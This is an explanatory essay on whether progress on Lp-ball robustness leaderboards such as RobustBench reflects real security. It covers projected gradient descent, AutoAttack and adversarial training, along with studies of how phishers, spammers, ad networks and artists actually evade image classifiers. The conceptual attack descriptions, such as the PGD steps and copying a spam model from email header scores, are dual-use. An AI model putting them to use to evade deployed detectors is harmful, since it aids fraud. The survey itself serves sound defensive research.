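# Whether progress on Lp-ball robustness benchmarks measures meaningful security

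## What does a fixed-budget robustness benchmark measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that anyone who knows the inner workings of such a network can make it mislabel an image by altering the image so slightly that people see no difference. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has built to make a model err, and a model is robust to the extent that it labels such inputs correctly.

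A long contest between attacks and defences followed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, reported more than 3,000 papers on the subject and noted that it was often unclear which defences worked. Comparing defences requires a rule about what the attacker may do, since an attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck can change any classifier's answer. Most researchers adopted a rule that caps the size of the change. Public leaderboards, chiefly RobustBench, rank classifiers by how often they stay correct when an attacker may alter each test image by no more than a fixed amount.

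### Norm, budget and ball

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which benchmark code scales to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a change, δ, which is another list of 3,072 numbers. An *Lp norm* measures the size of δ. L-infinity is the largest change to any one value, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 is the number of values changed. The *budget*, ε, is the largest size of δ the benchmark allows, measured in a chosen norm. The *Lp ball* around an original image is the set of all inputs within the budget.

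The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses L-infinity with a budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may raise or lower any number of values by up to eight levels each, about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the maximum amount gives a change with an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

CIFAR-10 also has an L2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5, less than a third of the L2 length of a change that uses the full L-infinity budget of 8/255. Spread evenly over the image, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3 levels per value. But the attacker may instead spend it all on a single value, moving it by half its range, far more than the L-infinity rule permits. Neither ball contains the other, and a score under one norm does not convert into a score under the other. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in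 1,000 classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values, so a change that uses the full budget has an L2 length of about 6.1, even though each value moves half as much as on CIFAR-10.

These budgets are conventions that Croce and colleagues took from earlier papers, where they had been chosen to be small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. An *invalid adversarial image*, one inside the budget that people no longer give its original label, would violate this condition.

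### From single images to a score

Security researchers describe an attacker with a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The leaderboard's attacker wants the model to give a wrong label, no matter which one, and can make any change to the input that stays inside the ball. The attacker also has full access to the model, including its internal weights, which makes this a *white-box* attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

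*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* puts the attacker into that calculation. For a classifier f and n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, the ideal quantity is

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket is worth 1 when the classifier gives the right label and 0 when it does not. The minimum runs over every permitted change, so one bad point anywhere in the ball sets that image's term to 0, however many harmless points surround it. (The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.)

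The formula takes the worst case over the allowed perturbations of each image, then averages across images. A robust accuracy of 74% means that the model classified 74 of every 100 test images correctly under attack and failed on the other 26. This doesn't guarantee robustness for any one image, because a user with a new photograph can't tell from the score which group it belongs to. The average also weights every test image equally, whereas an attacker who can choose the starting image would choose one of the 26.

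Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a large network. A CIFAR-10 ball can hold 17 to the power of 3,072 images even if only whole colour levels are allowed, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Leaderboards instead publish the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack found within the budget. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but the search may miss attacks that exist. The published number is therefore an upper bound on the quantity in the formula, and better attacks can only lower it.

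*Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label. The share of correctly labeled images with such a proof is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds out of their rankings because these often fall far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained to be provably robust. One small network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board was trained this way, and its provable accuracy of 32.24% nearly meets the upper bound of 32.64% set by its accuracy under attack. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

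### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The workhorse among attacks is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It turns the ordinary method of training a network inside out. Training uses a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and lowers it by adjusting the weights while the images stay fixed. PGD keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. On CIFAR-10, under L-infinity, it goes like this:

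1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, this gives the direction in which a small move would raise the loss, and how steeply.
3. Move every value by a small step, say two levels, in the direction that raises the loss. Steepness plays no part in this step: each value has its own allowance, and the attacker loses nothing by using all of it.
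4. Project back into the ball. A value that began at level 100 and has climbed to 110 returns to 108, the edge of its allowance.
5. Compute a new gradient at the new point and repeat, often for dozens of rounds. The attack succeeds if the label changes.

In symbols, with step size α, loss L and Π for the projection, each round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{t}),y\big)\Big)$$

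Small changes to each input value can have a large effect because they add up. If the loss were linear in the input, the most damaging change within the budget would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's 3,072 components. RobustBench lists an ordinary classifier with no defence at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

PGD is a local search. With a badly chosen step size or too few iterations, it can get stuck in a flat region of the loss and miss a nearby adversarial example, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

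*Adversarial training* is training on inputs that are attacked afresh at each step. The procedure takes a small batch of training images and runs several rounds of PGD on each, against the model as it stands at that moment. It then computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The altered images have now served their purpose, since they were the worst cases for weights that no longer exist, and the next batch begins with a new attack. Written out, with θ for the weights, the aim is

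$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum in adversarial training is nearly the same search as the inner minimum in the formula for robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues chose the leaderboard's threat models to match the ones that developers use in training. An adversarially trained model is therefore tested on the same norm it was trained on, usually with the same budget, so a high score is primarily evidence that the robustness it learned in training carries over to new images.

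Adversarial training with ten rounds of PGD adds ten passes through the network to each training step, so it takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this as the reason the method is hard to scale up. Adversarial training has nonetheless outlasted most of its rivals. The version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 is still listed on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and Croce and colleagues found that the best entries were variants of the same method with additions such as extra training data.

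### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

In the early years each team attacked its own defence with its own settings, and many published scores turned out too high. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed the choice of settings in 2020 with *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four automatic attacks. Each attack runs only on images the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail.

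AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. The first is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. The second is the same PGD with a loss based on the gap between the model's score for the right label and its highest score for a wrong label, divided by the spread among the scores. Dividing by the spread keeps this loss unchanged when all the output scores are multiplied by a large constant, which can shrink the cross-entropy gradient almost to nothing. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, whereas PGD looks for the largest loss inside a fixed ball. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients, so it can succeed when misleading gradients make the other three fail.

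AutoAttack tests every model in the same way. An *adaptive attack* is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works, and adaptive attacks have broken many defences that had withstood standard ones. Croce and colleagues respond partly by restricting which models RobustBench accepts. A model must have gradients that are not zero throughout, return the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation procedure while it classifies. Defences that lack these properties tend to hinder gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. The organisers concede that these restrictions could bias the ranking against kinds of defence that nobody yet knows how to score.

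To join the leaderboard, developers submit the trained model and a public paper describing the method. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves, though they may list a developer's own figure for a while, marked as unverified. They also invite outsiders to attack the entries, and the table lists both the AutoAttack score and the *best known* robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any attack has produced. A warning appears when Square Attack cuts the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on four of the leaderboards, 98 of them on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity.

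### The scores in 2026

As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity board was still a model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They trained it with 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Of every 100 test images, the model misclassifies about six with no attacker present and another twenty under attack. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that can be added to a network after training. With this operator, the Bartoldson model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adaptive attack, which puts it second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the original Bartoldson model first. On ImageNet, the highest score Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 was 62.12%, for another MeanSparse model with a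 clean accuracy of 78.80%. The previous record was 59.56%. The 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack and is probably too high, because adaptive attacks lowered MeanSparse's score by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board. A similar drop on ImageNet would remove most of the gain. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on any of these boards dates from 2024.

Critics of the benchmarks argue that real attackers have no reason to keep every colour value within eight levels of a given photograph, so higher robust accuracy is poor evidence of protection against them. Defenders reply with the *necessary-condition argument*, which holds that a model that fails inside the Lp ball will also fail against stronger, realistic attackers. They also value the ball as a testbed because its rule is exact enough to distinguish defences that work from those that only seem to.

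## What can real attackers do, and what do they do?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the claim that small perturbations endanger deployed systems. They asked which systems were at risk, who would attack them, and whether those attackers would choose small perturbations. One of the five, Ian Goodfellow, had helped establish the Lp-ball test. They surveyed papers proposing defences and found that well over fifty used the Lp-ball rules. Few of these papers discussed a real system at any length, and the team knew of none that had used the rules to secure one.

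Some researchers define an adversarial example by the attacker's purpose alone, with no reference to a starting image. Under this definition, a security analysis has to begin by stating what a particular attacker can submit.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues call the set of permitted inputs the attacker's *action space*. They distinguish five, which run roughly from least freedom to most.

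- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a starting input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers face this limit and found no compelling one.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker still starts from a given input, but may do anything to it that keeps the content. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a model that looks for copies. Pirates crop the picture, add a large background or film a television screen.
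- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person. Suppose cameras at a guarded site match faces against a list of banned people, while guards who do not know those faces watch for odd behaviour. Any member of a banned group may try to enter, in any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may build any input that carries a certain payload. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
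- *Unconstrained input.* A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition may show the camera anything at all.

An Lp ball is centred on an existing input, and the size of an attack is measured as the distance from that input. Someone pirating a broadcast of a boxing match starts with such an input, but a spammer who draws an image from scratch does not. Malware authors are in a similar position. Some already encrypt the payload and randomise the code that decrypts it, so that each copy looks different. They don't take a random malicious file from the defender's training set and look for the fewest features to change.

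The people who see the input also have different roles. Viewers of the pirated match are accomplices and will tolerate a bad picture. The guards at the entrance are opponents, but they judge only whether a face looks normal and have no original to compare it with. When somebody posts intimate images to harass the person in them, the people who see the post are bystanders, and the attacker needs them to recognise the victim.

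Timing matters too. On a leaderboard, the developer fixes the model and the attacker then moves with full knowledge of it, whereas spammers and the people who build spam filters continually adapt to each other. A defender who moves after the attacker can collect samples of the attack and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues cite a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as an example of the work they want. Spammers were misspelling telltale words, and the filter could handle misspellings. It would still have failed in the worst case, but it countered an attack that spammers were already using.

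### The stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often use self-driving cars as a motivating example. Somebody makes a tiny change to a stop sign, the car's classifier misreads it, and the car drives into the junction. Gilmer and colleagues ask how a person who wanted to cause this would do it.

To make a subtle adversarial sign, the attacker needs skill in machine learning and either a copy of the car's model or some luck, because a perturbation built on one model may not fool another. The perturbation also has to work in different light, from different angles, and at the many sizes the sign appears as the car approaches. Evtimov and colleagues made physical signs that fooled a classifier, but their alterations were plainly visible and still took a lot of effort and expertise.

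An attacker can knock over a traffic sign without knowing anything about machine learning. This works against every model and in any light because the sign is no longer there to read. An attacker can also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of a different one.

A self-driving car needs a control system that stays safe when a sign is missing or misread, even without an attacker. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions that should have a sign lack one, pedestrians wear shirts that show speed limits, and no detector finds every stop sign. If the car has such a system, an attacker gains much less by subtly altering a sign. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that making a classifier robust to tiny changes is an improvement if it then reads ordinary signs slightly worse.

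Unless attackers have some reason to spare human drivers, they are more likely to knock down a sign than to alter it so that only machines misread it, because knocking it down is easier. An altered sign might stay up for weeks, though, while a fallen one endangers human drivers too and any passer-by can report it. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety can strengthen an attack in such ways, but they are asking which attack a defender should expect.

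Other common examples are also unconvincing, because a person can catch an attack that fools only the machine. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, the photograph goes to a human reviewer, whereas a clear spray that overexposes the plate defeats both camera and reviewer. A cheque that makes a cash machine read too large a sum fails once a bank teller looks at it. Someone who has to pass both a face scanner and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with glasses that fool only the scanner.

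### What phishers and spammers do

The arguments so far rest on plausibility. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in working systems. Their team included staff from Meta, Norton's research group and the security firm Robust Intelligence. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures that held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Victims have reasons to keep such incidents quiet, so the low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare.

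Their study of phishing is stronger. A security company gave them access to the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to judge screenshots of web pages, for instance by recognising logos and login forms. The team took the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and had passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers checked these one at a time for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates.

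They then sorted the 100 pages by tactic, and many pages used more than one. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped it or other elements on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Others stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it, or misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of the tactics requires computing a gradient.

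The method could have missed gradient-based attacks, though. Analysts received only pages that made the detector uncertain, so pages that it confidently passed as harmless were left out of the sample. The researchers also picked out candidates by eye, and a logo whose colours have shifted by a few levels looks unchanged, so they were least likely to catch the kind of attack used in the leaderboards. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they would have to ask the phishers to rule out gradients with certainty. Their sample does show that crude methods can make a commercial detector uncertain, and a phisher who has such methods has little reason to use more elaborate ones.

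In a 2021 contest, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could see only the phishing probability that each detector returned. Four teams beat all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers commonly measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, and the winning team used the fewest. But that team was two people who took all 42 days of the contest, while the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12. The winners had considered copying the detectors and attacking the copies, but decided this would take too many queries and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

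Attackers on a large platform have to get past more than a classifier. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots, so it blocks anyone who sends thousands of test queries in a short time. The next two check how the account gained access and how it behaves. The last is a content classifier, the part that most research papers attack, which looks at the post itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the response may vary between identical attempts.

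Weaknesses can also lie outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the step that prepares an image for a classifier. This step turned the attacker's picture into a different one, which the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would have given the same label, even though it was wrong for the original picture.

The argument extends beyond images to network intrusion detection, where models watch traffic for signs of an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks in this setting as impractical. Outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor freely query it, and they cannot change each feature of network traffic separately because the features depend on one another. However, the paper's claim that nobody has documented a real intrusion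 that used gradients comes from earlier work by Apruzzese, so it is not an independent observation.

Few academic papers study the areas where attackers with a financial motive already operate. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 5% ran their experiments on malware, phishing or network intrusion, while 63% used images. One in five tested a real system. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave a practitioner's reason for caring less about adversarial examples. He argued that finding one by optimisation takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, and many simpler attacks already get through.

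### How much access outsiders have

Even an attacker who wanted to use the methods in the literature would need access to the model. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI models or data what an outsider could see or change in one of their projects. They recruited the participants through social media, Slack groups and LinkedIn between April and July 2023.

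White-box evasion requires that outsiders can obtain the model and feed it inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents to a survey by Grosse and colleagues reported allowing both. 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs and read outputs, which is the access a black-box attack needs. About a quarter gave outsiders no access at all. Black-box attacks work by trial and error, so the number of queries allowed also matters. Grosse and colleagues compared respondents' answers with the minimum number of queries that eleven published black-box attacks had needed.

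| Queries an outsider may make | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks fall in a query range that hardly any company uses. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against anyone who allows more, and about 24% of respondents do, so the literature is less detached than it looks. Grosse and colleagues find that researchers are too generous to the attacker, but also that the conditions for all six attacks they examined, including evasion, occur in practice.

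The 4.1% is the share of projects open to white-box attack, and no one tested whether an attack would succeed or checked whether one had taken place. The figure also leaves out insiders and thieves. For models that ship inside a product, Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who installs such an app has the model on their own phone.

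Surveys of attitudes are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 companies in 2020 and found that most could not answer questions about adversarial machine learning, and worried mainly about *poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. In 2022 Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?" Presumably some of these practitioners had weighed the risk and found it small, while others had never thought about it. Many developers told Boenisch and colleagues in 2021 that they hadn't, and that kind of unconcern is not evidence of safety.

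### When a robust model is worth its price

Whether a company should pay for robustness depends on how often attackers come and what they cost it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in 2025, turn this into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and let cₙ and cₐ be the costs of an ordinary error and of an error that an attacker causes. The ordinary model fails on every attack, and the robust one fails on attacks only as often as it fails on everything else. The two models then cost the same when

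$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=(1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big]$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so it needs an accuracy of at least 94.05% to be worth using.

If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, then under the equation the robust model can give up 8.7 points. At a hundred times, it can give up almost 48. Raff and colleagues regard such ratios as realistic in some businesses. In lending, for example, a borrower who received a loan by mistake may repay it or be taken to court, while a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate.

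The same calculation works for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The top-ranked model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 1.1 points lower clean accuracy than the undefended classifier and 73.71 points higher robust accuracy. If errors on clean and attacked inputs count equally, the robust model is better once about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. This comparison somewhat understates the loss of clean accuracy, because an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same extra images, would probably beat the undefended classifier on clean inputs. The bigger problem is that the 1.5% must be attacks inside the ball, and Apruzzese and colleagues found little evidence of those.

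Training costs make robust models even harder to justify. If D is the extra cost of robust training per prediction and all errors cost the same, a robust model is worthwhile only if the cost of an error exceeds D/(pA − z). If z is larger than pA, it isn't worthwhile at any error cost. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Adversarial training with ten rounds of PGD takes only about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, so their estimate of D may be too high.

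To find out where p is likely to be high, they use their own judgement to rate nine combinations of attack and access for a typical company. They consider poisoning unlikely, and think companies can handle theft of models or training data with other tools, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to protect individual records. They rate evasion with limited or no knowledge of the model "realistic", and it is the only kind of attack for which their scheme favours robust models. They rate white-box evasion, the leaderboard's threat model, "impractical", with p close to zero.

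Their reason is that someone with that much access usually has an easier route. A person who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could edit the patient's record instead. A malware author can hide a program's contents with off-the-shelf "packing" software. White-box knowledge also tends to come from an earlier break-in, in which case a robust model is the second line of defence behind ordinary computer security.

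Raff and colleagues would also try cheaper measures first against realistic evasion. A company can require a credit card to use the model, or add hand-written rules that are hard to get around. It can retrain every few months, so that attacks built against the old model become outdated. It can also have people carefully label a random sample of predictions, which gives an upper bound on p and helps the company determine whether it has a problem.

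Raff and colleagues tried this reasoning on eight cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required in-person registration and a cryptographic key. In another, a printed sticker worn on a hat stopped a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. The sticker worked much less well on other models, and it attracts attention that the wearer wants to avoid.

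Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance and found the text strings that its machine-learning detector treated as signs of a harmless file. Adding those strings to malware got it past the detector. The product has to run on customers' computers, so anyone can take it apart, and Raff and colleagues see robust machine learning as one of the few workable answers. But this attacker can add as much material to a file as needed, and limiting how far each existing value may move does not address that. Raff and colleagues use "robust" for any model that is hard to subvert, so they are not specifically recommending Lp robustness.

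They recommend robust models for governments, whose opponents include other states, and for banks, where a successful attack pays well. They also recommend them for companies whose models go into other companies' products, because one compromised model could expose every customer. They advise everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans, because as a company fixes its easier weaknesses, the model eventually becomes the easiest target.

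### Attackers who are too strong

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the standard attacker is allowed to do too little. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue that the same attacker knows too much and is allowed too many attempts. These criticisms are compatible, because a threat model covers knowledge and access as well as permitted changes. The leaderboard's attacker has the model's weights and can run it without limit, but can change each colour value by at most eight levels. A phisher typically has no weights and little feedback, but has no such limit on changes. A robust accuracy of 73.71% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on a model's accuracy against someone in the phisher's position, who may miss attacks that the benchmark finds and may succeed with attacks that it forbids.

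Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers came to assume a strong attacker because adaptive attacks had broken so many early defences. Reviewers began to expect a new defence to survive an attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited queries, including attacks that nobody had yet devised. Under this standard, a defence has to be almost perfect, and it has to sit inside the model because the attacker may bypass everything else. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing such methods, either alter the model or filter its inputs. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023.

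They argue that attacks receive less scrutiny, and criticize a 2023 paper on hospitals that use a model to flag staff who open patient records without good reason. In the paper's attack, a doctor or nurse makes extra record requests to disguise the illicit one. If the attacker knows every request in a week's log, all of the covering requests escape the detector. If the attacker has accurate knowledge of only 30% of the log, 25% escape. In an average log, 30% is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 a week. Someone with access to the whole log would probably belong to the hospital's IT staff and could bypass the detector.

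They propose defending the system around the model. An attack that works by trial and error sends the model a run of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Eykholt and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers under RobustBench's L-infinity budget while a monitor looked for near-duplicates among recent queries. The monitor caught most of the attacks before they succeeded, especially when the classifier was adversarially trained, because a robust model takes more queries to fool. It raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands. RobustBench can't measure this kind of defence because it scores a model on each image separately and gives the attacker the weights.

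Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor has weaknesses. An attacker can hide the probing among harmless queries, which requires more queries, or spread it over several accounts. An attacker can also send only ordinary images, use the answers to train a copy of the model, and develop the attack on the unmonitored copy. Researchers at Silent Break Security used a similar method against the email security company Proofpoint. Its software wrote the spam model's scores into email headers, and the researchers collected enough of these to build a copy and craft messages that got past the original. Eykholt and colleagues agree that if an adversarial input is already finished when it reaches the model, only a robust model will stop it.

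## Are there real attacks in which the change must be small?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker needs an indistinguishable change, but they agreed that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable one. A less noticeable change is easier to deny and may work for longer before somebody spots it. But an attacker who merely benefits from subtlety can use a cruder change, or start from a different input, when subtle changes fail.

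A counterexample therefore needs an attacker who must start from a particular input and whose attack would fail if the change were visible. Even then, an Lp benchmark is informative only if its budget roughly corresponds to what people notice.

The closest example in the 2018 paper to an attack that requires a small change is a command hidden in a voicemail or television advert, which a voice assistant then obeys. Gilmer and colleagues had to assume that the assistant never confirms the command aloud and that a person who might become suspicious is listening. Earlier experiments had hidden commands both in recordings 99% similar to the originals and in noise that no listener could understand. Which of the two sounds more suspicious depends on where the device is.

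### Adverts altered to pass an ad-blocker

Within months, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) described a stronger candidate, attacks on *perceptual* ad-blockers, a newer kind that judges how a page looks. Most ad-blockers instead recognise adverts by their web address or page code, using volunteer-maintained lists, and publishers rewrite their code to escape the lists. Replying directly to Gilmer and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues argued that attacks on perceptual ad-blockers fit the small-change rule exactly.

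The attacker is an ad network or a website trying to get adverts past an ad-blocker. An ad network has to show a particular advert designed by another company, so it can't keep trying different adverts until one gets through. The website wants to keep the visitors who see the result. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission also require adverts to be recognisable, so the attacker can't just delete the "Sponsored" caption or the small AdChoices logo that many networks display. The attacker has white-box access, because the ad-blocker runs on visitors' computers and anyone can download it.

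Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers on pages from ten news sites. Some classifiers came from existing tools, and the team trained the others, including one modelled on Sentinel, an unreleased project from the makers of Adblock Plus. Two networks that classify individual page frames failed on every attacked advert under an L-infinity budget of 2/255. A detector that searches for the AdChoices logo failed every time at 4/255, the budget also used on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. Some of the classifiers were already weak, and one missed 21 of 39 adverts without any attack.

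The Sentinel-like classifier was harder to attack because it takes in a screenshot of the whole page, while the ad network controls only the advert's rectangle and doesn't know what will surround it. Even so, a single pattern used on all the adverts on the BBC's sports pages succeeded 95% of the time at 4/255. A website has more control than an ad network, and could hide every advert in the test from the classifier by laying a 99% transparent image over the page.

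Tramèr and colleagues treat a small Lp norm as sufficient for invisibility, but they don't claim that it is necessary. One of their seven classifiers, *average hashing*, shrinks an image to a fixed size, records whether each pixel is brighter than the mean, and compares the resulting bits with those of a known logo. Small Lp changes hardly affect the bits, but adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo defeated the method every time without changing how the page looked. A good score inside the Lp ball would not have shown whether the classifier could resist this attack.

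Attackers of ad-blockers also have some room to make visible changes. A visitor would hardly notice a new version of the AdChoices logo, because so many already exist that an exact comparison with twelve of them missed 33 of the 41 logos on the test pages. A website that only wants to detect ad-blockers can add a harmless-looking footer that the classifier mistakes for an advert. This worked on 19 of 20 pages, and a visitor has no original footer to compare it with. Companies are sometimes even willing to inconvenience their visitors. Facebook placed hidden false ad labels in ordinary posts so that ad-blockers would break the page for the people who used them.

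Tramèr and colleagues showed that the attack works and that someone has a reason to use it. But the evasion they found in use, by Facebook among others, tampered with page code, which was enough to get past the ad-blockers of the time.

### Copies, watermarks and cloaks

Average hashing is a simple form of *perceptual hashing*, which gives similar-looking images similar short codes. Platforms use these codes to find copies of images they have already banned. Like the boxing-match pirate or the harasser who posts intimate images, someone who evades a hash does not need to hide that the picture has been edited. The edit must preserve the content, but an Lp budget is a poor measure of whether it does. Hash evasion is therefore weak evidence against the 2018 claim.

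Removing a watermark comes closer to requiring a small change. An image watermark is a faint signal that a picture's maker, or the company whose AI generated it, embeds so that software can identify the picture later. The remover wants a usable copy, and visible damage lowers its value. But the copy's buyer or reader has normally never seen the marked version, so the remover doesn't have to stay within a fixed distance of it. They can change textures or shift the whole picture slightly, as long as the result looks good. Gilmer and colleagues note that moving an image by a single pixel is subtle to a person but, for most images, large in every Lp norm.

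Artists who *cloak* their work have the strongest reason to keep a change small. A cloak is a faint alteration meant to stop an image generator trained on the picture from learning the artist's style. The artist can't start from a different image, because the cloak has to protect this one, and visible marks would spoil the work the artist is trying to show or sell. In the benchmark's terms, the artist is the attacker and the generator's developer is the defender, so greater robustness would help the developer copy the artist's work.

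The order of moves also differs from the leaderboard's. The artist has to publish first, and the developer can then take any amount of time to clean the picture or train on it differently. Robust accuracy measures the errors of a finished classifier, whereas a cloak is supposed to interfere with training. The artist does need the change to be small, but the score does not measure whether the cloak works. These arguments from incentives are weaker evidence than the measurements on ad-blockers.

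### Altered images and vision-language models

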